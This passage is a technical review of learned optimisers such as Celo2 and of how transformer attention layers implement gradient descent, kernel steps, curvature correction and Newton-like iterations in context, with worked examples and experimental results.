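Here $\eta_t$ is the user's learning rate, and the formula leaves out weight decay. Outputs of $(3, 4)$ and $(0.003, 0.004)$ now produce the same update, about $(0.85, 1.13)$ times the learning rate. The network can still make some parameters in a tensor move more than others, but it can no longer change the overall size of the tensor's update.

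In ablations on the 30-million-parameter language model, normalising the learned optimiser's output lowered the validation loss from 3.961 to 3.812. Adding the normalisation only after meta-training gave 3.992, so the optimiser had to be trained with it. Task augmentation mattered more, as the loss without it was 4.417. Augmentation draws a random factor $\tau$ between 0.001 and 1,000, stores the weights divided by $\tau$, and multiplies them by $\tau$ whenever the model runs. The model initially computes the same function, but its gradients are $\tau$ times as large. With $\tau = 10$ and an unchanged learning rate, a gradient descent step changes the weights the model uses 100 times as much, and an Adam step 10 times as much. Augmentation can therefore expose an optimiser to a wide range of conditions with only four tasks.

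The team also used the results on this language model to choose settings for Celo2, such as the width of its network, so these ablations are not a fully independent test of transfer. Another reason for caution is that the user had to retune the learning rate of both optimisers as the language models grew. The best rate fell 23-fold for Celo2 and 99-fold for AdamW between the smallest and largest models.

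The full version of Celo2 also contains hand-written parts. It uses Adam for embeddings and for one-dimensional parameters such as biases, and it orthogonalises the updates to weight matrices. Orthogonalisation keeps the directions in which a matrix stretches its inputs but makes the amounts of stretching roughly equal. The hand-written optimiser Muon orthogonalises ordinary momentum instead of a learned update. In one experiment with the 124-million-parameter model, this was the only difference between the two optimisers, and the final losses were 3.35588 for Celo2 and 3.35636 for Muon. Celo2's default version, which takes larger steps relative to Adam's, finished at 3.36785.

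The difference is only 0.0005, so momentum could replace the learned part here with almost no effect on the final loss. The learned rule also trained this model stably by itself, without orthogonalisation or Adam. But much of Celo2's success at scale seems to come from structure that people designed.

The gradient-history optimiser has even more built-in structure. Its weights on past gradients are never negative and add up to 1, and it then multiplies the result by

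$$s = 2\,\sigma\big(z_0 + 0.5\tanh(q)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $z_0$ is fixed after meta-training and $q$ depends on the current state. For any $z_0$, the largest possible $s$ is at most 2.7 times the smallest. The optimiser therefore resembles momentum with a nearly constant learning rate and a flexible memory. It does not cancel the scale of the gradients as Adam does. The most informative competitor would be momentum with a tuned learning rate, which is missing from the comparison. Even default momentum was better in two of the nine graph tests and on one of the two vision measures.

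The BERT results are also hard to credit to the learned rule alone. Either optimiser by itself ended with a loss above 3.8. Using the learned rule for only the embeddings and output layer, and Adam for the rest, gave a loss of 3.484, nearly as good as the opposite split. Choi and colleagues report no repeated runs for the language models. The advantage also depended on extra memory at test time. With only the six history slots used in meta-training, which cover 63 steps, the loss rose from 3.463 to 3.824, slightly worse than Adam's.

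### What the known mechanisms predict

Maheswaranathan and colleagues analysed their optimisers on the task families used in meta-training and left transfer to later work. The later studies described here did not test whether learned schedules, clipping or momentum cause failures outside the meta-training setting, so the predictions below are hypotheses.

If a GRU optimiser's learning-rate schedule depends on drift in its hidden state, the schedule should run out when the optimiser works for much longer than the 200 steps of its meta-training runs. In the earlier toy schedule, $\alpha_t = 0.95^t - 0.7^t$, the learning rates of all steps add up to only 16.7, with 91 per cent of that in the first 50 steps. A parameter with a constant gradient of 1 could therefore never move further than 16.7, even in a million steps. A real GRU's learning rate may instead settle at a positive value, possibly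 an unsuitable one, and the optimiser would then continue like momentum with a constant learning rate. To test whether the schedule has run out, one could extend a run to 2,000 steps and then return the hidden state to where its learning rate peaked. If progress resumes, the exhausted schedule was limiting it.

This hypothesis predicts stalling, so it doesn't explain the divergence that Harrison and colleagues describe. Results from two newer designs are compatible with it. Celo stretches its schedule to fit the planned length of the run. After meta-training on runs of up to 5,000 steps, it scored 1.85 on runs of 10,000, while a smaller version of VeLO scored 0.34. The gradient-history optimiser with 63 steps of memory has no internal clock that could run out, and it trained BERT for 100,000 steps. This evidence is indirect because both designs differ from the GRU optimisers in many other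 ways.

An optimiser that uses momentum could also stall because its constants don't suit the new task's curvatures. If it has learned the best constants for curvatures between 1 and 100, it would use a momentum constant of about 0.67 and a learning rate of about 0.033. On a new task family that has directions with curvature 0.01, the optimiser would remain stable but need about 4,600 steps to reduce the error in those directions 100-fold. With retuned momentum, it would need about 230. The loss curve might look the same as it would with an exhausted schedule, but the effective learning rate should stay constant if momentum is the problem.

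Clipping learned on one range of gradient sizes should work poorly on another. Multiplying a loss by 100 makes every gradient 100 times as large without moving the minimum. Adam's steps would hardly change. For a GRU optimiser that takes in raw gradients, most gradients would fall on the flat part of its update function, so it would lose information about their relative sizes. The MNIST optimiser, whose update curve bends back at large gradients, might even take smaller steps than before. Dividing the loss by 100 should instead make clipping rare and the steps roughly 100 times shorter.

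Task augmentation helps, which fits this hypothesis but does not establish it, because augmentation changes the scale of the weights as well as the gradients, and Celo2 normalises gradients before they reach its network. Rescaling only the loss, with no new meta-training, would be a cleaner test. The same test would be useful for the gradient-history optimiser, whose limited control over $s$ suggests that its steps would grow almost in proportion to the loss.

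## How one attention layer can perform one step of gradient descent

Unlike the optimisers discussed so far, a transformer that learns in context changes no parameters, so any model that it fits to its examples must be in its activations. As von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, showed, a single attention layer is enough for the simplest case: its output can equal the effect of one gradient descent step. (Von Oswald's work on sequence prediction, *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, builds on this result.)

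### A weight change as a change to the targets

Suppose that the input contains $N$ examples $(x_i, y_i)$, where each $x_i$ is a vector and each target $y_i$ is a number. A linear model with weights $w$ predicts $w^\top x_i$, and its squared loss is

$$L(w) = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(w^\top x_i - y_i\big)^2$$

One gradient descent step with learning rate $\alpha$ changes the weights by

$$\Delta w = -\frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(w^\top x_i - y_i\big)\,x_i$$

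The term in brackets is the residual, the prediction minus the target. After the step, the residual on example $i$ is

$$(w+\Delta w)^\top x_i - y_i \;=\; w^\top x_i - \big(y_i - \Delta w^\top x_i\big)$$

Changing the model's weights by $\Delta w$ gives the same residuals, and therefore the same loss, as keeping the old weights and lowering each target by $\Delta w^\top x_i$. So a network with fixed weights can take a gradient step by editing the targets stored in its activations.

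### Keys, values and queries

An attention layer works on a list of vectors, the tokens. It multiplies each token by learned matrices to produce a key, a value and a query. To update token $j$, it takes the dot product of that token's query with every key, and these products determine how much of each value it adds. Standard attention first passes the dot products through a softmax, which turns them into positive weights that sum to 1. Linear self-attention uses them directly:

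$$e_j \leftarrow e_j + P\sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i\,\big(k_i^\top q_j\big)$$

Here $e_j$ is the token and $P$ is another learned matrix. Von Oswald and colleagues put each example's input and target into one token, $e_i = (x_i, y_i)$, and chose the matrices as follows.

| Part of the layer | What it contains | Role in the gradient step |
|---|---|---|
| Key $k_i$ | $x_i$ | The example's input |
| Value $v_i$ | $(0,\; w^\top x_i - y_i)$ | The example's residual |
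| Query $q_j$ | $x_j$ | The input whose target or prediction changes |
| Matrix $P$ | $\alpha/N$ times the identity | The step size |

The zero in the value leaves the inputs alone. The target becomes

$$y_j + \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(w^\top x_i - y_i\big)\,x_i^\top x_j \;=\; y_j - \Delta w^\top x_j$$

which is exactly the edit that the gradient step requires. The token for a test input $x$ starts as $(x, -w^\top x)$. The same update turns its last entry into $-(w+\Delta w)^\top x$, and reversing the sign gives the updated model's prediction. The starting weights $w$ are part of the value matrix, so they are the same for every prompt. Only $\Delta w$ depends on the examples.

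Take the examples $(1,2)$ and $(2,4)$, a starting weight of 0, a learning rate of 0.2 and a test input of 3. The residuals are −2 and −4, so gradient descent changes the weight by

$$\Delta w = -\tfrac{0.2}{2}\big(-2\cdot 1 - 4\cdot 2\big) = 1$$

and the new model predicts $1 \times 3 = 3$. The attention layer multiplies the test input by the two keys, which gives 3 and 6. It then uses these products to weight the targets:

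$$0.1 \times (2\cdot 3 + 4\cdot 6) = 3$$

The examples follow $y = 2x$, so the correct answer is 6, and one step has moved the prediction halfway there. The layer has also replaced the two examples' targets with their remaining errors, 1 and 2, which a further layer can reduce.

Gradient descent and attention do the same multiplications in a different order. Gradient descent first combines the examples into a weight, then applies it to the test input. Attention, as usually computed, compares each example with the test input and never forms the weight. A probe looking for the weight's value, 1, in this layer's activations could therefore fail even though the layer computes the gradient step exactly.

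### Does training find these weights?

To test whether training leads to this construction, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on noiseless regression tasks, each with ten examples in ten dimensions. The inputs lay between −1 and 1, and every task had newly drawn weights. They compared the trained layer with the constructed layer, which had a starting weight of zero and a learning rate tuned on 10,000 tasks. Across five random seeds, the trained layer reached the same loss as the constructed layer's gradient step.

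They also compared the models that the two layers implied. With the examples fixed, each layer's prediction is linear in the test input, so its derivative with respect to that input is the implied weight vector. During training, the cosine similarity between the two vectors came very close to 1, meaning that they pointed in nearly the same direction. The predictions also became almost identical.

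Comparing the weights is more direct. As in the later work on sequence prediction, the comparison has to use products of the weight matrices, here one for the keys and queries and one for $P$ and the values. Multiplying one product by a constant and dividing the other by it doesn't change the layer's output. After the team corrected for this constant, a plot showed that the trained products closely matched the constructed ones. Averaging the trained and constructed products entry by entry gave a layer with the same loss as either. This supports the match in weights, because averaging two networks that compute the same outputs in different ways usually gives a poor network.

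When the team then scaled the inputs up, the trained layer and the gradient step got worse in the same way, because a learning rate tuned for small inputs is too large for bigger ones. Doubling the inputs in the example above gives the points $(2,4)$ and $(4,8)$ and a test input of 6. Both methods then predict 24. The right answer is 12, and least squares would be correct at either scale.

This test is weaker than it looks because doubling the inputs also doubles the targets, which makes the output of a linear attention layer without bias terms grow eightfold whatever its weights are. The gradient step from zero also grows eightfold, so if the two methods agree at the training scale, they must agree at every other scale. The other scaling test was more informative because it scaled the hidden weights that generate the targets and left the inputs unchanged. A gradient step from zero is proportional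 to the targets, whereas a layer with different weights could have added terms that don't depend on the targets or that multiply them together. The trained layer matched the gradient step in this test too.

The trained layer and the gradient step both diverged when applied many times in a row, which the layer had never had to do in training. When each update was reduced to 75 per cent of its size, both lowered the loss steadily for 50 steps.

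Together these results identify what the layer computes, but "gradient descent" is not the only accurate name for it. From a starting weight of zero, the prediction is

$$\hat y = \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\,\big(x_i^\top x\big)$$

This is also a sum of the targets weighted by how similar each example is to the test input, which is a form of kernel smoothing. Von Oswald and colleagues acknowledge the equivalence but argue that the smoothing view is too limited, because a deeper network can reduce the error over several layers, as repeated gradient steps do. For a single layer, no experiment can distinguish the two descriptions, because they describe the same computation.

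### What the construction leaves out

The construction differs from an ordinary transformer in three main ways: it has no softmax, it puts each input and its target in one token, and it leaves the test token out of the keys and values. The last difference matters least, because if the starting weight is zero, the test token's value is also zero and including it would change nothing.

Putting each input and its target in the same token is a bigger assumption, because in text they usually occupy separate positions. Von Oswald and colleagues showed that a preceding attention layer could copy each target into its input's token. They then trained a two-layer network on alternating inputs and targets. Its final loss matched that of one gradient step, not two, and it took about ten times as long to train. Shortly before the loss fell, the first layer's output at each position became highly sensitive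 to the next token, as copying would require. They could train this network only with a softmax in the first layer.

In the layer that takes the gradient step, however, softmax makes gradient descent harder to implement. A single softmax attention head did not match gradient descent, but a layer with two heads came much closer. For a small dot product $z$, the exponential inside the softmax is roughly $1 + z$, and the 1 gives every example some weight regardless of its input. A second head with the opposite sign can remove the 1, since $(1+z) - (1-z) = 2z$. The trained weights showed a related cancellation, in which the unwanted entries in the two heads' key-query products had opposite signs and summed to almost zero. The two-headed layer still had a slightly higher loss than the gradient step. Layer normalisation, which rescales each token, also made the match worse.

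### When one step is the best a layer can do

A single gradient step solves these regression tasks poorly. Ten noiseless examples determine the ten weights exactly, so least squares would make no error, but the best single step still has about half the squared error of always predicting zero. Training does not find a better method because a single linear attention layer cannot implement one.

Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2023), in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner*, proved this for inputs and true weights drawn from standard Gaussian distributions, with noise of variance $\sigma^2$ in the targets. Every setting of the layer that minimises the training loss predicts $\eta\sum_i y_i\,x_i^\top x$, a gradient step from zero. Their proof starts by rewriting the loss as a constant plus the average squared distance between the layer's implied weights and the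 ridge regression solution $\hat w$, which is the best possible estimate here. Ridge regression has to invert a matrix built from the examples, which involves division, and the layer can only multiply and add. Gaussian data favour no direction over any other, so the best approximation available to the layer is a multiple of $X^\top y$, the sum of each input times its target. The best multiple is

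$$\eta = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\hat w^\top X^\top y\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert X^\top y\rVert^2\big]}$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over prompts.

Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, covered Gaussian inputs that vary more in some directions than in others. They kept the true weights standard Gaussian and left out noise. The optimum is then one step of preconditioned gradient descent, which multiplies the gradient by a matrix so that steps differ in size by direction. If the inputs have variance $\lambda_i$ along direction $i$, the matrix multiplies the gradient in that direction by

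$$a_i = \frac{1}{\frac{N+1}{N}\,\lambda_i + \frac{1}{N}\sum_k \lambda_k}$$

Take two directions with variances of 1 and 0.01.

| Examples in the prompt | Multiplier for variance 1 | Multiplier for variance 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.83 | 8.9 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 91 |
| Limit | 1 | 100 |

As the number of examples grows, the multipliers approach the inverse variances, and a single step comes close to the exact solution. With few examples, the sum over all variances limits the large multiplier, which would otherwise amplify chance variation in the sample. If every direction has variance 1, the multiplier is $N/(N+d+1)$ in $d$ dimensions, and the best step leaves a fraction $(d+1)/(N+d+1)$ of the error. In ten dimensions, this fraction is 52 per cent with ten examples and 10 per cent with a hundred.

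The multipliers are part of the layer's weights, so training sets them once for all prompts. Least squares computes the corresponding matrix from each prompt, so it can still work when the inputs change in ways that make a trained layer fail.

These theorems describe the optimum but don't show that training reaches it. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* partly fills this gap by proving that an idealised, continuous form of gradient descent reaches the optimum for a one-layer linear transformer. The theorems about the optimum also assume Gaussian inputs, whereas von Oswald and colleagues drew theirs uniformly from a range, so the theorems explain that earlier experiment well but don't strictly apply to it.

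Mahankali and colleagues found that the targets affect the optimum much less than the inputs do. Under symmetry conditions, the optimum is still one step of gradient descent on a linear regression objective even if the training targets come from a nonlinear function, such as a random neural network. They think this is probably because the architecture prevents the layer from using more complicated structure in the targets.

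If so, a network that can divide might learn a different method. Hagiwara (2026), in *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task*, tested this on regression with one input variable and an intercept. The least-squares slope is the covariance of inputs and targets divided by the variance of the inputs. Hagiwara built a small network of linear attention layers that uses layer normalisation to perform this division. On the two examples above, the formula gives a slope of 0.5/0.25 = 2 and a prediction of 6, with no iteration. (Hagiwara's network approximates the formula well only for long prompts.)

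Hagiwara also reports that a trained network relied mainly on this closed-form calculation. The training conditions favoured that outcome. The targets were least-squares predictions, and a penalty pushed weights towards zero, which may suit a construction with many zero weights. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that linear attention always leads to gradient descent.

### Softmax attention as a kernel step

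With softmax, an attention layer no longer matches a step of ordinary gradient descent on linear regression, but it matches a different kind of gradient step. In *Softmax > Linear*, Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025) studied classification, where each target $y_i$ is a vector with a 1 for the correct class and zeros elsewhere. They first showed that linear attention can take one gradient step from zero weights on the cross-entropy loss, the usual loss for classifiers. The resulting class scores have the same form as before, $\frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_i y_i\,(x_i^\top x)$.

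A linear model can also work on transformed inputs $\varphi(x)$, which let it learn curved boundaries between classes. One gradient step from zero then gives $\frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_i y_i\,k(x_i, x)$, where the kernel $k(x_i,x) = \varphi(x_i)^\top\varphi(x)$ measures the similarity of the two inputs. (Von Oswald and colleagues had used a related idea for sine waves, with a small feed-forward network supplying the transformed inputs to an attention layer.) A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, in which similarity falls with distance at a rate set by a width $\sigma$:

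$$k(x_i,x) = e^{-\lVert x_i - x\rVert^2/2\sigma^2}$$

If all inputs have length 1, this is proportional to $e^{x_i^\top x/\sigma^2}$, which is what a softmax computes before it normalises. A softmax layer can therefore produce the scores

$$c\,\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\,\frac{e^{x_i^\top x/\sigma^2}}{\sum_j e^{x_j^\top x/\sigma^2}}$$

Dragutinović and colleagues interpret this as one kernel gradient step with a learning rate that adapts to the context. The rate is lower when many examples lie near the test input, because they make the denominator larger.

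In this interpretation, the learning rate, and so the size of the step, depends on the test input, whereas ordinary gradient descent fits one model and uses it for every test input. One could equally call the formula a weighted vote in which examples near the test input count for more.

To test the formula, the team trained softmax layers on tasks with five classes and 100 five-dimensional examples. They chose the formula's $c$ and $\sigma$ by grid search and compared its predictions with a trained layer's on 512 prompts. On each prompt, the two gave almost the same loss, probability of the correct class and spread of predicted probabilities. The layer's weights also resembled a construction that implements the formula, closely enough for the team to read values of $c$ and $\sigma$ from the trained weights.

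They then removed one part of the mechanism at a time. A kernel step with a well-chosen width but a constant learning rate was about as accurate as the full softmax layer, though its loss was higher. The learning rate multiplies all the class scores for a test input equally, so it changes the confidence of a prediction but not the predicted class. A softmax layer with a fixed, poorly chosen width did much worse. The main advantage over linear attention therefore came from learning the width.

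Not every trained layer followed the formula. Most assigned a test input the labels of similar examples, but some attended to the most distant examples and ruled out their labels. The Gaussian kernel cannot describe the second strategy because it assigns lower similarity to more distant examples. Layers with the same architecture and task can therefore learn different procedures, and evidence from one trained network's weights may not apply to another network.

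### A layer that learns a different rule from its teacher

Zhang and Cao (2026), in *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent*, found a setting in which softmax attention and a gradient rule match exactly. They considered two classes, labelled $y_i = 1$ and $y_i = -1$, and gave the layer tokens $z_i = y_i x_i$ together with one token that holds the current weights $\theta$. The inner model is thus explicitly present in the activations. Its loss is

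$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{-\theta^\top z_i}$$

Dividing the downhill direction by the loss gives

$$-\frac{\nabla L(\theta)}{L(\theta)} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{e^{-\theta^\top z_i}}{\sum_j e^{-\theta^\top z_j}}\; z_i$$

The fractions are exactly the weights that a softmax produces when the keys are $z_i$ and the query is $-\theta$. One attention layer can therefore add $\alpha$ times this sum to $\theta$, which is a step of normalised gradient descent. (The term more often refers to dividing by the length of the gradient, but dividing by the loss is also common in work on this kind of classification.)

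Normalisation matters most when the loss is small. With a single input variable and tokens $z = 1$ and $z = 2$, a plain gradient step has length $1.5\alpha$ at $\theta = 0$ but only $0.086\alpha$ at $\theta = 2$, where both examples are already classified correctly. The normalised step has length $1.5\alpha$ at $\theta = 0$ and $1.12\alpha$ at $\theta = 2$.

Zhang and Cao then trained a softmax layer to imitate a teacher that took one plain gradient step. Each prompt came with random starting weights of length 1, and the training inputs were Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$ in each direction. They proved that, given enough examples per prompt, training converges to a layer that takes a normalised step with a learning rate of about $\alpha e^{\sigma^2/2}$. In experiments with 20 to 30 dimensions, the trained weights had the predicted pattern and the learned constants were close to the predicted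 values.

The layer can imitate its teacher while following a different rule because, in high dimensions, the factor $e^{\sigma^2/2}$ is roughly the loss at a random starting point. When the layer divides by the loss there, the factor cancels, and its step is nearly the same as the teacher's. The steps differ when the loss is far from this typical value. With $\sigma = 1$, the typical loss is about 1.65, so at a loss of 0.1 the layer's step is about 16 times as long as the teacher's. Zhang and Cao saw the effect of this difference when they applied a trained layer repeatedly to data from several other distributions. The layer stayed close to normalised gradient descent and classified better than plain gradient descent.

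They conclude that transformers may discover algorithms other than the one used to supervise them. "Discover" may be too strong here, because softmax always divides by a sum, so the layer could not represent the teacher's rule exactly. As with linear attention, training selected the best rule the layer could represent.

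## What deeper transformers add: curvature correction, Newton-like steps and momentum

One linear attention layer can take one gradient step, so a stack of layers could take one step per layer. Von Oswald and colleagues found that trained multi-layer linear transformers generally reach a lower loss than plain gradient descent does in the same number of steps, even with a tuned learning rate. The main explanations for this advantage concern how a network handles curvature.

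### Why unequal curvature slows gradient descent

Curvature measures how quickly the slope of the loss changes along a direction. On a squared loss, a gradient step with learning rate $\alpha$ multiplies the remaining error along a direction of curvature $c$ by $1 - \alpha c$. If one direction has curvature 1 and another 0.1, a learning rate of 1 removes the error in the steep direction in one step, but the error in the flat direction falls by only 10 per cent per step and takes 44 steps to shrink 100-fold. A higher rate reduces the flat direction's error faster, but above 2 the steep direction's error grows with each step. The best compromise, about 1.82, reduces both errors by 18 per cent per step and still takes 23 steps to shrink them 100-fold.

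Only the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest, called the condition number, affects this count. In linear regression the curvatures are the eigenvalues of

$$S = \sum_i x_i x_i^\top$$

up to a constant factor. They depend only on the inputs, so a layer that changes the inputs stored in its tokens also changes the curvature that later layers meet.

### Curvature correction in trained layers

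Von Oswald and colleagues found that trained layers do this. While it takes a gradient step on the targets, each layer also updates every input, including the test input:

$$x_j \leftarrow x_j - \gamma \sum_i x_i\,(x_i^\top x_j) = (I - \gamma S)\,x_j$$

Along a direction of curvature $c$, this multiplies the inputs by $1 - \gamma c$. Curvature contains the inputs twice, so it becomes

$$c\,(1-\gamma c)^2$$

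With $\gamma = 0.5$, curvatures of 1 and 0.1 become 0.25 and 0.09, and their ratio falls from 10 to about 2.8. Gradient descent would now need 7 steps instead of 23. If the next layer applies the correction with $\gamma = 2$, the two values become almost equal, at 0.063 and 0.061.

The correction can also do harm. With $\gamma = 1$, a curvature of 1 becomes 0. The layer has then erased that direction from the inputs, so later layers can no longer reduce the error there. A network therefore needs a $\gamma$ suited to the curvatures that usually occur.

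Von Oswald and colleagues call gradient descent with this correction GD++. They tested it on a network that applies the same layer twice. GD++ with one learning rate and one $\gamma$ matched the network's loss, and the two still agreed on rescaled inputs and targets. Averaging the trained weights with constructed ones did not reduce performance. In a similar network that applies its layer three times, the weights had the one-step pattern plus the row of equal diagonal entries that the correction requires.

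As expected, the learned value of $\gamma$ fell as prompts got longer, from 0.179 with 10 examples to 0.029 with 100. $S$ is a sum over examples, so it grows with their number, and a smaller $\gamma$ is needed. For 25 examples, the curvatures across 10,000 tasks ranged from 0.097 to 7.7. By the formula above, the learned value of 0.099 cuts the worst possible ratio from about 80 to about 16. Von Oswald and colleagues describe their explanation of the speed-up as heuristic, and it predicts slightly larger values of $\gamma$ than those learned in training.

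The evidence is weaker for a five-layer network in which each layer has its own weights. GD++ matched the network's predictions almost perfectly when each layer had its own fitted learning rate and $\gamma$, ten numbers in all. But averaging the trained and constructed weights usually raised the loss, and the predictions matched less well on inputs far from the training range. Weights in different layers can compensate for one another, so averaging may have failed because the two sets of weights were poorly aligned rather than because the network had learned a different algorithm.

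### Momentum and noise in linear transformers

When targets are noisy, the best estimator is ridge regression with a penalty that grows with the noise. A network that handles many noise levels therefore has to estimate the noise from the prompt, as well as account for curvature. Vladymyrov, Sandler and colleagues (2024) studied linear transformers in this setting in *Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners*.

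They first proved that a linear transformer's prediction at every layer $l$ has the form $w_l^\top x$, where $x$ is the original test input. The weights $w_l$ can depend on the examples in complicated ways, but the inner model is always linear. The token for example $i$ holds

$$\big(M_l x_i + y_i u_l,\;\; a_l y_i - w_l^\top x_i\big)$$

The matrix $M_l$ records how the layers so far have transformed the inputs, and $a_l$ how they have rescaled the targets. The vector $u_l$ appears when a layer mixes targets into inputs. If each layer's weight matrices are diagonal, the updates are

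$$u_{l+1} = (I - \Lambda_l)\,u_l + \Gamma_l\, S\,(a_l w^* - w_l)$$

$$w_{l+1} = (1+s_l)\,w_l - \Pi_l\, S\,(a_l w^* - w_l) - \Phi_l\, u_l$$

where $w^*$ is the least-squares solution. The expression $S(a_l w^* - w_l)$ is proportional to the gradient of the squared error on the rescaled targets. So $u$ accumulates gradients and partly forgets them, as a velocity does, and then feeds into the weights.

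These equations resemble momentum less closely than they appear to. In classical momentum the decay and the learning rate are constants, whereas here $\Lambda_l$, $\Gamma_l$, $\Pi_l$ and $\Phi_l$ all depend on the prompt and on earlier layers. In the full version of the result, $\Phi_l$ is proportional to the squared error left after a least-squares fit. On noiseless data this error is zero if there is an exact fit, so the velocity term vanishes and $u$ can influence $w$ only by changing how the layer preconditions the gradient. The momentum that Maheswaranathan and colleagues found in recurrent optimisers does not depend on noise in this way.

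With diagonal matrices, four numbers describe everything that a layer does, however many attention heads it has.

| Number | What it controls |
|---|---|
| $\omega_{yx}$ | The gradient step on the targets |
| $\omega_{xx}$ | The curvature correction |
| $\omega_{yy}$ | Rescaling of the targets and the prediction, by an amount that depends on the sum of squared targets |
| $\omega_{xy}$ | Mixing of targets into inputs, which creates $u$ |

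GD++ uses only $\omega_{yx}$ and $\omega_{xx}$, and the other two let the network respond to noise. If $\omega_{yy}$ is negative, large remaining targets shrink the prediction, much as a ridge penalty does. For 20 examples with inputs of variance 1, ridge regression shrinks the least-squares weights to roughly $20/(20+\sigma^2)$ of their size, which is 95 per cent at $\sigma = 1$ and 69 per cent at $\sigma = 3$.

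The effect of $\omega_{xy}$ appears one layer later. Vladymyrov and colleagues show that if one layer mixes targets into inputs and the next takes a gradient step, the step size is approximately

$$-\omega_{yx}\Big(1 + \omega_{xy}\sum_i r_i^2\Big)$$

where $r_i$ are the errors of the least-squares fit. With 20 examples in ten dimensions, $\sum r_i^2$ averages $10\sigma^2$. If $\omega_{xy}$ were $-0.005$, the factor in brackets would be about 0.95 at $\sigma = 1$ and 0.55 at $\sigma = 3$, so the network would take smaller steps on noisier prompts.

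They trained networks with one to seven layers on prompts of this size, drawing a new noise level $\sigma$ for each prompt, and compared them with three versions of ridge regression. The first used a single penalty for all prompts, the second estimated the noise from the least-squares errors, and the third added two tuned corrections to that estimate. When $\sigma$ ranged from 0 to 4 or higher, four layers were enough to beat the second version. Networks with five or more layers matched or beat the third. An iterative form of the second version that avoids inverting a matrix needs about 100 gradient steps to match the exact form.

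Networks restricted to GD++ did about as well as ridge regression with one fixed penalty. The comparison shows that the two extra numbers matter, but it removes both at once, so it does not separate the effect of rescaling from that of variable step sizes or the velocity. The trained matrices were also only mostly diagonal. When training used only $\sigma = 1$ and $\sigma = 3$, full matrices gave lower error than diagonal ones at those two levels and higher error at levels absent from training, so the four numbers may not completely describe the full networks.

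### Newton's iteration

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, argue that standard transformers do something closer to Newton's method than to gradient descent. A second-order method uses curvature as well as the gradient. The version they consider improves an estimate $M$ of the inverse of $S$ and uses it to compute the weights:

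$$M_{k+1} = 2M_k - M_k S M_k, \qquad w_k = M_k X^\top y$$

Along a direction of curvature $c$, let $m_k$ be the estimate of $1/c$ and $e_k = 1 - c\,m_k$ its relative error. Then

$$e_{k+1} = 1 - 2c\,m_k + c^2 m_k^2 = e_k^2$$

Each iteration squares the error, while a gradient step multiplies it by a constant. The table compares squaring with halving from the same starting error.

| Steps | Error halves | Error squares |
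|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.063 |
| 3 | 0.063 | 0.0039 |
| 4 | 0.031 | 0.000015 |
| 5 | 0.016 | 0.0000000002 |

Repeated halving would take 31 steps to reach the last value in the right-hand column. Low curvature slows Newton's iteration only slightly, because an estimate that is far too small roughly doubles at every step until it is close to the correct value.

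Fu and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer with softmax attention on noiseless regression in 20 dimensions, with up to 40 examples. The set-up comes from *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context* (2022), which notes that least squares is the optimal estimator for this problem. Any method that works well should end near the same answer, so they studied how the transformer reached it. They froze the network, trained a new linear readout on each layer, and found how many steps of each algorithm gave errors most similar to that layer's.

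From layer 3 to layer 9, each layer added the equivalent of about three Newton iterations. The number of gradient descent steps needed to match the transformer grew exponentially over these layers, and some single layers were equivalent to hundreds of steps. In a harder test, the inputs had a variance of 100 in half the directions and 1 in the other half, and the directions changed from prompt to prompt. The transformer still matched 21 Newton iterations, as it had on the easier data, while gradient descent needed 2,000 steps. A fixed preconditioner learned in training could not explain this result, because no single matrix suits every prompt.

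These experiments rule out one plain gradient step per layer, but they do not show that the network uses Newton's iteration in particular. BFGS, a method that builds up curvature information from successive gradients, also matched the layers' rate of progress, and Fu and colleagues claim only that the network approximates some second-order method.

They also constructed a transformer that runs Newton's iteration exactly, but the trained network differs from it. The construction needs $k + 8$ layers for $k$ iterations, so 12 layers would allow only four iterations, whereas the trained network matched 21. It also needs five layers at the end to turn the inverse into a prediction, but new linear readouts could already extract useful predictions from the trained network's middle layers. These readouts are probes, so they do not show that later layers build on the predictions.

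### Probes and algorithm selection

In Akyürek and colleagues' probes, $X^\top y$ became readable before the least-squares weights. This order fits both Newton's iteration and gradient descent, since both use $X^\top y$. Small neural network probes recovered both quantities better than linear probes did, so the network stores them in a more complicated form than the known constructions do. The probes drew mainly on the target tokens, where each new example becomes complete. A probe for the inverse of $S$ would better distinguish the two algorithms, because only Newton's iteration has to estimate it.

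Akyürek and colleagues also compared networks of different depths on prompts with too few examples to determine the weights. One-layer networks were closest to a single gradient step, though not very close. Networks with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, and those with eight or more matched least squares. Akyürek and colleagues describe these changes as transitions between algorithms, but a single iterative method could produce a similar sequence. Stopping gradient descent early leaves the weights too small, mostly in directions of low curvature, and a ridge penalty has a similar effect.

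A network might instead contain several estimators and choose between them. In *Transformers as Statisticians*, Bai, Chen and colleagues (2023) constructed two kinds of transformer that do this. The first fits ridge regression with several penalties to part of the examples, then uses the penalty with the lowest error on the rest. The second computes a summary of the prompt before fitting anything, and uses it to choose, for example, between linear regression and classification.

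They also trained a transformer on regression prompts with noise of either 0.1 or 0.5. It came close to the best possible error at both levels, and given 20 examples, it beat ridge regression with any single penalty. Networks trained at one noise level did poorly at the other. These results show that the network adapts to the noise, but not that it does so by selecting between finished estimates. The linear transformers that Vladymyrov and colleagues studied instead adapt by gradually changing step sizes and scales.

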